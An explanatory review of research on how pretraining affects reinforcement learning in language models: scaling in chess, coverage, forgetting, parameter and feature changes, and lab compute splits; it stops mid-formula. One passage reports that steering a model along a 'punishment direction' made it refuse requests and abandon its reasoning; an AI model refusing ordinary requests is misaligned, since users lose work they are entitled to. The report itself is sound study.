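In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) chose chess because a program can check every move and even small models can learn to play. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next part of a move in games between people on the website Lichess. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, so their reasoning consists of chess moves instead of words. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the models on puzzles with one correct line of play. A model received a reward of 1 if it got every move right and 0 otherwise.

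The RL experiments used 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, with four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters. After RL, the models' scores closely tracked their pretraining losses, with a rank correlation of 0.93 after a small amount of RL and 0.99 after the largest amount. Pretraining loss predicted scores better after a lot of RL than before any.

The researchers summarized the results in one formula:

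$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$R$ is the share of puzzles the model solves on its first attempt, $L$ is its pretraining loss, and $C$ is the compute used for RL. $f(L)$ is the value of $R$ at a fixed reference amount of RL compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$. The slope $g(N,T)$ is how much each tenfold increase in $C$ adds to $R$. The slope rose with the number of pretraining tokens, $T$, and less strongly with the number of parameters, $N$.

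Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model with a lot of pretraining scores 50% at the reference amount of RL and gains 10 points from each tenfold increase in RL, while one with less pretraining scores 35% and gains 6 points. With a tenth of the reference amount, they would score 40% and 29%. The tenfold increase in RL widens the gap from 11 to 15 points, so more RL makes better pretraining more valuable.

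The formula approximates only the rising part of an S-curve like the one Khatri and colleagues found for ScaleRL. The estimated slopes shrank on easy puzzles, where the stronger models had little room to improve.

Shen and colleagues also looked for the best split of a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. At small budgets, starting RL sooner did not make up for the weaker starting model. As the budget grew, extra pretraining helped less, and the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. They also used their formula to estimate splits they had not tried, and put the best share for RL at about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. These results count somewhat against Han and colleagues' proposal to begin with RL, although the chess models never started RL without any pretraining.

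The best split of compute between pretraining and RL is different when the user can use more than one attempt. RL raised pass@16 in the smallest model, mostly early on, but left it nearly flat in the larger ones and sometimes lowered it slightly. More pretraining often raised pass@16 more than using the same amount of compute for RL did.

### What RL did to individual moves

In chess, the researchers could also see how RL changed the probability of each legal move. If RL only sharpened these probabilities, as power sampling does, raising the old ones to a single power would reproduce the new ones. This worked only moderately well, and the best power varied a lot from one position to another.

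On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already the model's most likely choice, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. This helps explain the flat pass@16, because once RL has made a wrong move more probable, the model is likely to repeat it on most of its 16 attempts.

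The models' written reasoning also improved unevenly. After RL, the models proposed better moves and considered more alternatives, but they did not look further ahead and still struggled to find lines of more than five moves.

To check the pattern on ordinary text, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model and saved 14 versions, trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the versions with lower pretraining loss again scored higher, and those pretrained on more tokens improved faster.

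In both experiments, however, the pretraining data closely matched the subject of the RL. The chess models were pretrained on chess games, and 70% of the language model's text came from a collection of mathematical web pages. The results show that more pretraining on a subject makes RL on that subject more effective, but they don't show how much unrelated text would help.

### Applying RL early in pretraining

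In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest point in pretraining at which RL works. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and ran RL on versions saved along the way. After 4 billion tokens, well short of the 20 billion that a common rule of thumb would give a model of this size, RL raised accuracy on school word problems from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone matched the usual SFT followed by RL, even though it used no worked solutions.

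The early successes were unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved and others did not, though they differed only in their random starting conditions. The researchers report the runs that worked, so 18% is achievable with RL at that stage but higher than a developer should expect.

On harder competition problems, RL alone did worse than SFT followed by RL. Bansal and colleagues tried to remedy this in two ways. They first used a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, which scored higher than the small model before and after RL but didn't gain more from it. They then added about 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the small model's pretraining, which made its gain from RL much larger. About a billion of those tokens were worked solutions to problems in the style of the test, so this was deliberate preparation for the RL tasks. The result shows that developers can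 use pretraining to prepare a model for particular kinds of RL, but not that broader pretraining would have the same effect.

RL applied directly to the base model raised pass@32 as well as pass@1. When SFT came first, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that SFT causes the narrowing that others attribute to RL. That may be true of their model, but in Yue and colleagues' tests, base models often overtook RL-trained ones only after more than 32 attempts per problem.

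In the same experiment, RL left the average score on six tests unrelated to mathematics essentially unchanged, while SFT lowered it by 4 to 8 points. This difference may come partly from SFT's learning rate, which scales the size of each adjustment to the parameters and was 40 times as high as RL's.

Bansal and colleagues then combined RL and SFT. At each step they calculated an update from each method, starting from the same parameters, and applied the average. This produced the highest pass@32 of all the methods that used one worked solution per problem. It also preserved the scores on the other six tests, but pass@1 was lower than with RL or SFT alone.

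### Coverage

In the same experiments, a base model's pass@k was a good guide to its score after RL. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer a theory that would explain this. A model has good coverage if it gives a reasonable probability to good answers, even if it rarely chooses them first. They measure gaps in coverage as follows:

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

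This is the chance that an answer $y$, drawn from the training data for a prompt $x$, is at least $N$ times less likely under the model than in the data. Lower values are better. For example, if an answer has a probability of 10% in the data and 0.1% under the model, the ratio is 100. The answer counts as missing when $N$ is 50 but not when $N$ is 200, because 200 attempts have about an 18% chance of producing it at least once, which is higher than its 10% probability in the data.

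Chen and colleagues prove that a simple method, in which a model makes $N$ attempts and a scorer picks the best, works if and only if this measure is low. They say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary for RL.

A model can have a low loss despite gaps in coverage because the loss is an average. Suppose model A gives every good answer a seventh of the probability it has in the data. Model B gives nine-tenths of the answers exactly the right probability but makes the rest a million times too unlikely. The loss exceeds its minimum by $\ln 7$, or 1.95, for model A and by $0.1 \times \ln 1{,}000{,}000$, or 1.38, for model B. Model B has the lower loss, but it will almost never produce a tenth of the good answers, while model A can find all of them with about seven times as many attempts as a model that matches the data.

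Pretraining still tends to improve coverage. When a model makes an answer in the training text $N$ times too unlikely, its loss on that answer is $\log N$ higher than it would be with the right probability. A model that makes many answers far too unlikely therefore can't fit its training text as well as one that doesn't. Chen and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that coverage can improve faster than the loss and that long answers don't hurt it in the same way. But in one of their experiments, coverage sometimes got worse later in training while the model's overall fit to the data kept improving. So the loss isn't guaranteed to be the excellent guide that it was in the chess study.

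The theory also assumes that the training data contain good answers to the task at a reasonable rate. So it explains how pretraining prepares a model for RL on problems that people have written about, but not on problems whose solutions are missing from the data.

Starting RL from the model with the highest pass@1 (its success rate on a first attempt) can also be a mistake. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares several versions of a model after RL and finds that strong scores just before RL do not by themselves identify the best starting point. In robotics, *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports that a version with wider coverage but a lower pass@1 can do worse early in RL and then benefit if training continues long enough.

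### Component skills and complete solutions

A model might lack coverage because it is missing a skill, or because it has all the skills but never combines them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested the difference with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134.

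Qu trained three small models on different combinations of examples and then gave them all the same RL on problems that required both operations. The table shows pass@1, in percent, before and after RL.

| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17 | 0.1 → 23 | 0.5 → 40 |
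| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6 → 45 | 55 → 98 | 5 → 31 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75 → 99 | 96 → 99 | 19 → 87 |

Models that had learned both operations separately could perform each one almost perfectly, but two of the three learned nothing from RL because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A hundred examples of combined operations were enough for those two to start learning from RL.

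Before RL, Gemma solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for RL to raise its score to 48%. A developer who looked only at the test problems would have wrongly predicted that RL would fail.

The third row is harder to explain because its models almost always failed when Qu asked them to perform G by itself, but used it correctly in some complete solutions. Testing skills one at a time can therefore miss skills that a model has. Qu accepts that the experiment does not show that measuring component skills improves predictions beyond what counting complete successes provides. The experiment also uses tiny models and artificial tasks whose components are obvious, unlike those of writing a legal brief.

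### Learning from poor rewards

Pretraining also affects how good the reward has to be. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran RL with only eight problems, with many wrong answers in the answer key, or with no answer key. They compared Qwen models, which were pretrained on a lot of mathematics, with Llama models, which were pretrained on less.

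Trained with reinforcement learning on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept earning more reward for about 300 steps and gained 30 points on a standard mathematics test. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model nearly reached its maximum reward within 55 steps but gained only 11 points. The Qwen models also kept most of their gains in mathematics and science when 70% of the answer key was wrong, while Llama's results deteriorated at 50%. When models were rewarded for agreeing with their own most common answer instead of an answer key, only those specialized in mathematics improved.

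The ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 32 points on the mathematics test whether RL used eight mathematics problems or eight science problems. The similar gains suggest that RL mostly brought out what pretraining had already taught the model, or got it to present its answers properly.

Llama may have failed because it had memorized answers. The researchers found that it often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them, but they used another language model to judge the reasoning, so this evidence depends on that model's accuracy. A lack of variety didn't cause the failure, because Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's.

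Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides pretraining, so Rahman and colleagues also changed a Llama model directly. They continued its pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then used SFT on solutions with full reasoning. RL then worked in all three situations. SFT on reasoning helped somewhat without the extra pretraining. The extra pretraining did little when the SFT examples left out the reasoning, apart from modest gains when the answer key was full of errors.

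Developers often call such an added stage midtraining. *MidTool* (2026) describes midtraining for models that use software tools. The midtrained models learned faster at the start of RL, but by the end, models without midtraining earned almost as much reward in the training environment. The midtrained models were still clearly better on tests outside that environment, so the training reward alone would have understated the benefit of midtraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) also reports that a midtrained model kept its lead in RL, but over just 20 steps, too few to show whether it would gain more.

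### When longer pretraining makes a model worse

More pretraining can make later training less successful. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The base model kept improving as pretraining increased from 2.3 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. But after SFT on example conversations, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version at following instructions and about 2% worse on several standard tests. It fell to the level of a model with half as much pretraining. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

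One possible explanation for why longer pretraining can lead to worse results after fine-tuning is that it makes models more sensitive to changes in their parameters. Adding the same amount of random noise to the parameters of small models did more damage to those with longer pretraining, and fine-tuning had a similar effect. At first, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so more pretraining helps. Eventually, the damage from fine-tuning outweighs the improvement. Smaller updates can delay that point, but they may also stop the model from learning the new task well.

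OLMo-1B had about 3,000 pretraining tokens per parameter, roughly 150 times the rule of thumb. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter. Larger models might avoid the problem, or they might need more tokens before it appears. Some commercial models approach OLMo-1B's ratio. Meta's Llama 3 8B had nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

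How pretraining ends may matter as much as how long it lasts. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the problem to this practice because it leaves the model in a state where small changes to the parameters have large effects. In four 1-billion-parameter models, SFT with a lower learning rate did less damage to other abilities, even when the models learned the new examples equally well. The high learning rate may therefore have caused some of the harm from SFT that Bansal and colleagues observed.

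All of this evidence concerns SFT or random noise, and Springer and colleagues leave RL to future work. RL might do less damage if its updates are smaller, as they were in Bansal's experiment. But *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes research linking poor RL results to overtrained starting models whose outputs had become less varied. Shen and colleagues trained their language model on at most 200 tokens per parameter, so its steady improvement doesn't rule out problems at much higher ratios.

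### How laboratories divide their computing

The leading companies publish very little about how they split computing between the two stages, so nearly all the figures are outsiders' estimates. Kourabi and Dylan Patel reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had used GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. They believe that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models. If so, RL can improve a single pretrained model a great deal. Better pretraining may still have added a lot, as they also write that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains from larger pretraining runs.

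GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the low cost of expanding post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models had used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch estimates that new reasoning methods let developers cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining instead of $200 million.

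OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have required more experiments, more training tasks and more time than OpenAI could spare while competitors were catching up. By this account, GPT-5's smaller training run is not evidence that pretraining had stopped improving models. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs. According to OpenAI's figures, its pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as before, which suggests that it has at least returned to improving pretraining.

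The newest estimates of post-training compute relative to pretraining compute differ enormously between companies. The highest comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. A marketing blog by Digital Applied (2026) reports Cursor's statement that it used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model.

| Model or company | Post-training compute as a share of pretraining compute | Basis |
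| --- | --- | --- |
| Most models before September 2024 | About 1% | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch | Under 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Dylan Patel |
| Alibaba's Qwen, January 2026 | About 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Dylan Patel |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Cursor's statement, according to Digital Applied |

Cursor needs its model to be good mainly at coding, which helps explain its figure. A general model relies on pretraining for thousands of subjects that no RL task covers. In chess, the best share for RL was about 20% to 28% of total computing. This doesn't show that Google and Alibaba used too little computing for RL, because Shen and colleagues were maximizing performance at a single skill and had a large supply of ready-made puzzles.

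Compute is also a poor measure of what either stage contributes. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI's methods were less efficient. RL has probably become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, which also notes that there is little public data on how RL scales.

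RL's share of compute depends on whether it is measured in arithmetic operations or processor time. RL spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses processors less efficiently than pretraining does. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that processors reach 15% to 35% of their maximum speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, a company that used 10% of its arithmetic operations for RL would use about 18% of its processor time for it.

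## What reinforcement learning changes inside the network

Sutskever's phrase could also mean that RL damages the concepts that pretraining built inside a model. Researchers have looked for such damage by comparing models' scores on old tasks, parameters and internal activity before and after RL. They have mostly found that RL disturbs a model much less than SFT does. But a model can also lose abilities during RL, and comparing its average scores at the start and end can miss this.

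### How much models forget

Neural networks often lose old skills while learning new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured it in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. The researchers gave the model six unrelated tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and a coding test. Forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, so they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs RL and SFT could achieve between learning the new task and keeping old skills.

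As RL raised accuracy on the new task, scores on the old ones stayed nearly the same. SFT could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but only by losing some of the old abilities. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with sharp losses on the old tasks. The researchers trained without a KL penalty, the term usually added to RL to limit how far the model drifts, so it doesn't explain the difference. They saw the same contrast in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can.

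The harm from SFT depends partly on where the example answers come from. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from the Qwen family, on solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model forgot much more than the smaller Qwen model, presumably because the solutions were less like its own. The smaller Qwen model even scored higher than the RL-trained models on a graduate-level science test that was outside its training. So RL's advantage over SFT would probably be smaller if developers chose example answers to suit the model.

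### Why RL stays close to the original model

Suppose a question has two correct answers, X and Y. The base model gives X 40% of the time, Y 10% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 50%. RL rewards X and Y equally. If training removes the wrong answers and scales up the rest in proportion, the model will give X 80% of the time and Y 20%. If an SFT dataset contains only Y, the model learns to give Y every time. Both models are now always right, but their KL divergences from the base model are very different:

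$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.1} = 1 \text{ bit}, \qquad \log_2\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 3.3 \text{ bits}$$

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that scaling up the probabilities of the correct answers in proportion produces the always-correct model that diverges least from the original. They also prove that RL converges to the closest always-correct model that the network can represent, under assumptions that real networks don't fully meet. In practice, RL may go further and make the model answer only X. That model would still be only 1.3 bits from the original, so a model can lose most of its variety while staying close to the original.

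KL divergence depends on which model comes first. The theorem and the calculation above average over the trained model's answers, as the usual penalty does. But the best predictor of forgetting in the experiments averages over the base model's answers instead:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[\log \pi_0(y\mid x) - \log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\pi$ the trained one. In the example, this divergence would be infinite for both trained models, because they never give the wrong answers that the base model gave half the time. If both still give a wrong answer 1% of the time, and the model that imitates Y also gives X 1% of the time, the divergence is about 2.3 bits for the model that kept both correct answers and 4.6 bits for the one that imitates Y. The model that kept both correct answers is closer to the base model whichever way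 the divergence is measured.

The researchers tested the link between divergence and forgetting on an image classifier small enough to train hundreds of times. They trained it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about pictures of clothing. Divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting when they averaged over the original model's answers, and 93% when they averaged over the trained model's answers. The size of the change in the parameters explained only 34 to 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

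Training the classifier with SFT on labels as close as possible to its original answers caused even less forgetting than RL. RL therefore protects old abilities only by keeping the model close to its original behavior. In the chemistry task, a simplified RL method that learned only from the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full RL, while a method that used both good and bad answers from elsewhere did about as much damage as SFT. The protection seems to come from learning from the model's own attempts.

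Divergence doesn't fully explain forgetting, though. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes an RL-trained model that moved further from the original in KL divergence than an SFT-trained one, yet kept more of its earlier ability and more of the internal circuits behind it. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of distance and found two models that had moved almost equally far, though one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. A model trained with RL had moved about as far and forgot almost nothing, but it had learned little, improving from 44.8% to 47.2% on school word problems.

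### Which parameters change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the parameters of published models before and after RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of them unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15%. The changes from RL were spread across nearly all the layers. When the researchers repeated two training runs and froze every parameter that had not changed the first time, they got almost the same models, with slightly better average test scores.

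These figures make RL look more selective than it is. Developers usually store parameters in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The next value above 0.5 is about 0.504, so if training raises a parameter from 0.5 to 0.501, the stored number stays the same. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their RL in a more precise format, the model performed just as well, but nearly all of its parameters had changed by very small amounts.

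Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, recounted unchanged parameters with a test designed for bfloat16 and found that RL left 36 to 92% of stored parameters unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% for SFT. Each layer multiplies its input by grids of numbers, which can be split into components ordered by how strongly they act. RL hardly altered the direction or strength of the strongest components, while SFT altered both considerably. RL also changed the parameters most important to those components less often than chance would predict.

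The pretrained network seems to determine which parameters RL changes. Five RL runs from the same starting model changed many of the same parameters, even though they used different data and algorithms. The researchers then rearranged the parameters in two layers of another model without changing its outputs. In those layers, the overlap with an ordinary RL run fell to chance, but it stayed high in the other layers. So RL leaves the strongest structure from pretraining in place.

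None of this guarantees that behaviour stays the same. Morris and colleagues trained only 26 bytes of parameters, and this had a large effect on a model's mathematical performance. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models sometimes forgot a lot after small parameter changes and nothing after large ones. Parameter studies show that RL doesn't rewrite the whole network, but they can't show that a model has kept all its abilities.

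### What happens to internal features

Internal activity is closer to what people mean by a model's concepts. Shenfeld and colleagues gave models random Wikipedia paragraphs and compared which paragraphs each network represented as similar. A score of 1 would mean the pattern of similarities had not changed. The RL-trained model scored 0.94 against the original and the SFT-trained model scored 0.56, though both had learned the new task about equally well.

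Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked at individual features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They trained copies of two Qwen models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, on the same mathematics data with either RL or SFT. To match features between models, they used a sparse crosscoder, a separate network that learns one list of features for describing the activity of both the original and the trained model. Each feature $k$ gets a score:

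$$\text{NRN}_k = \frac{\|w_k^{\text{trained}}\|}{\|w_k^{\text{original}}\| + \|w_k^{\text{trained}}\|}$$

The two norms measure how much the feature contributes to describing each model. A feature that contributes equally to both scores 0.5. A score near 1 means training added the feature, and a score near 0 means the trained model no longer uses it.

Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT also produced many features with scores above 0.8 and a noticeable number near 0, but RL produced few at either extreme. The researchers found the same contrast in a Llama model. This is the most direct test of whether RL removes concepts, and it showed very little removal. The result isn't conclusive, because the crosscoder may miss structure that doesn't break down into separate features.

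Shi and colleagues also looked for the features behind RL's gains outside mathematics. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the RL-trained model got right, on five tests of science, medicine and common sense. They found 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one that were more active after RL on all five tests.

When the researchers switched these features off in the RL-trained models, the models got 14 to 46% of those questions wrong, depending on the model and the test. When they turned the same features up in the base models, these got 12 to 56% of the questions right. The researchers conclude that the base models already had the knowledge but did not activate it.

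That is plausible, but the choice of questions makes the effects look stronger. The base models had failed on all of these questions, so any disturbance that changed their answers could only raise their scores. With four options, a model that switches at random from a wrong answer to another will be right a third of the time. The features may also have more to do with answering properly than with reasoning. The smaller base model scored 20% on a common-sense test with five options, which is no better than guessing, and RL raised its score to 50%.

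### Whether models lose facts

Zhang, Kaniselvan and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Hierarchical Knowledge in LLMs*, found that models got better at recalling medical codes after RL. If RL overwrote knowledge, they should have got worse. One question was what code 57.95 stands for in a standard list of diagnoses and procedures. The answer is the replacement of a urinary catheter. A model that doesn't remember the code can still work towards the answer by recalling that codes 57.0 to 57.99 cover bladder procedures and then ruling out the other options.

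The researchers compared DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, with R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from the same base. They tried three prompts, the last of which told the model to recall how the codes are organised and then consider each option in turn. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, using the most common of three answers to each question.

| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 | Gap |
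| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give only a letter | 54.1 | 77.8 | 23.7 |
| Answer and explain | 63.2 | 79.0 | 15.8 |
| Recall the structure, then eliminate options | 71.7 | 79.2 | 7.5 |

Better instructions closed about two-thirds of the gap, so V3 must have stored many of the facts that it failed to produce at first. Part of the original gap arose because V3 had to answer at once, while R1 reasons before answering. In a second pair, the ordinary version of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored the reasoning version by 63% to 58% with the third prompt.

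Prompting removed only part of R1's advantage over V3. In a test on patent classification, R1 was better than V3 at recalling the path from one category to another, and its lead grew from 5 to 9 points as the paths got longer.

The researchers also compared the models' internal activity using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction. When the input was a statement of fact, such as what a code refers to, the similarity between the base and RL-trained models was 0.85 to 0.92 in most layers. When the input was a question about the fact, the similarity was 0.65 to 0.73 in the middle layers. This suggests that RL changed how the model retrieves a fact more than how it represents it.

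DeepSeek also used SFT to build R1, so RL may not account for all of the improvement. Medical codes and patent categories are also unusually well organised, which may help a model reason its way to an answer, but it can't do that for an isolated fact such as a minor politician's birthday. The study is good evidence against a general loss of knowledge, but RL could still make some isolated facts harder to recall.

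### Building on the model's own sense of success

RL may also work partly by using the network's existing internal structure. Cruz, Pona and colleagues found that the easier a feature was to extract after pretraining, the more likely the model was to rely on it after RL (*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*).

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained models in a maze whose symbols had no good or bad associations. They extracted one direction in the network's activity for rewarded paths and another for punished ones, and these directions were nearly opposite. Pushing a model's activity in the punishment direction made it express self-doubt, refuse requests and repeatedly abandon its line of reasoning in tasks unrelated to mazes.

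The directions had much the same effects in models that had never been trained on the maze. The researchers conclude that models already have an estimate of how well things are going relative to their goals, and that RL uses it. They call this estimate functional welfare and make no claim that models experience anything. The effects largely persisted when the researchers replaced RL with SFT, so learning that uses this estimate isn't specific to RL.

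In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar direction before and after RL in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In their maze, the model sometimes learned in advance that a wind would carry it to a reward or a punishment. Before RL, adding activity along the direction changed some of the model's moves. Removing the direction reduced the difference between the model's reactions to good and bad news by only 2% before RL, but by 19% after. The direction also predicted how much reward was still to come much better after RL.

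The direction could already influence the model before RL, but the model relied on it much more afterward. The evidence comes from one main training run, and a second run with different settings changed the model less. The starting model had also been through post-training, so this experiment can't show that the direction came from pretraining. The direction also isn't a pure measure of success, because it responded differently to the same outcome depending on whether the model had information about it in advance.

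If training acts on such a general signal, narrow training could have wide effects. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that indicates whether the model seems to be on the right track. They trained copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", by showing them pairs of preferred and rejected choices. After training, the preferred word scored higher along this direction. When told to use that word in naming parts of a program, the copies wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Training on one word had changed how they programmed, though nothing suggests that they had lost any knowledge of programming.

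Pretraining also affects the scores that RLHF trains a model to raise, because developers usually build reward models from language models. Christian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models. Those built from Llama gave higher scores to words about agency, while those built from Gemma gave higher scores to words about community and connection. The difference remained even when both were trained on the same human preferences, and the researchers traced it to the pretrained models.

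### What continued training can overwrite

An average score can rise while a model gets worse at some of the problems in the test. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) therefore tracked each problem separately in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time before RL, 70% at its best and 50% at the end. They call the 50-point rise the attained gain and the 20-point drop the unrecovered loss, which leaves a net gain of 30 points.

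Such losses can happen even when the set of training problems never changes. Once a model solves a problem on every attempt, it learns nothing more from that problem, so updates from other problems can weaken its ability to solve it. If every attempt then fails, RL has no successful attempts to relearn from.

To test whether this happens, the researchers saved the successful attempts from RL runs on logic puzzles, mathematics and code. They then used SFT to train new copies of the starting models on these attempts, either in their original order or shuffled. In all six comparisons, the original order led to larger unrecovered losses. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics.

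| Order of training | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Final pass@1 | Final pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 15.6 | 7.9 | 23.2 | 51.9 |
| Shuffled | 14.0 | 3.6 | 26.0 | 59.4 |

Both copies learned from the same solutions, so the difference must come from the order. Mixing earlier successes back into training reduced the losses in all six cases. It also reduced forgetting in actual RL, where the final pass@1 was about as high as before or higher.

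This is the best evidence here that RL can overwrite what a model has learned, but it doesn't show that RL undoes pretraining. The researchers measured how far the model fell from its best performance, which may have come from RL. In the invented example, the model forgot something and still ended up better than it started. They also tested models on the same kinds of problems used in training, so we can learn little from the results about poetry or law.

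Longer runs might do more damage. Zhu and colleagues explain why RL changes the model so little partly by a limit on how far each update can move its outputs, but many small changes can add up to a large one. After unusually long RL, more than 3,000 steps in one case, only 36 to 38% of the stored parameters in two models were unchanged, compared with 46 to 54% in three others trained from the same starting model.

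But the length of training isn't the only thing that matters. Mukherjee and colleagues found that, by their looser count, 86% of the parameters in DeepSeek's R1-Zero were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. R1-Zero is also far larger than the models in which researchers have measured forgetting and features. Shenfeld and colleagues used RL on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Shi and colleagues studied models with up to 8 billion.

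## Variety, calibration and human-like reasoning after post-training

Most of a model's internal structure survives RL, but post-training clearly changes its outputs, which are the only part people see. Post-trained models give less varied answers than base models, and their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right. These changes are the best evidence that post-training removes something pretraining supplied, though RL is often not the main cause. Some researchers also worry that heavy RL will make models' reasoning less like human reasoning.

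### Which stage makes answers less varied

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after SFT alone, though they contradicted one another about as often. The RLHF model also wrote better summaries, even of news articles, which it had not been trained to summarise. The researchers did not compare either model with the base model, so we can't tell how much variety SFT had already removed.

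Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out that RLHF can turn a slight preference into near-uniform behaviour. If training fully maximises the usual objective, with $\beta$ as the weight of the KL penalty, the odds between two answers become

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

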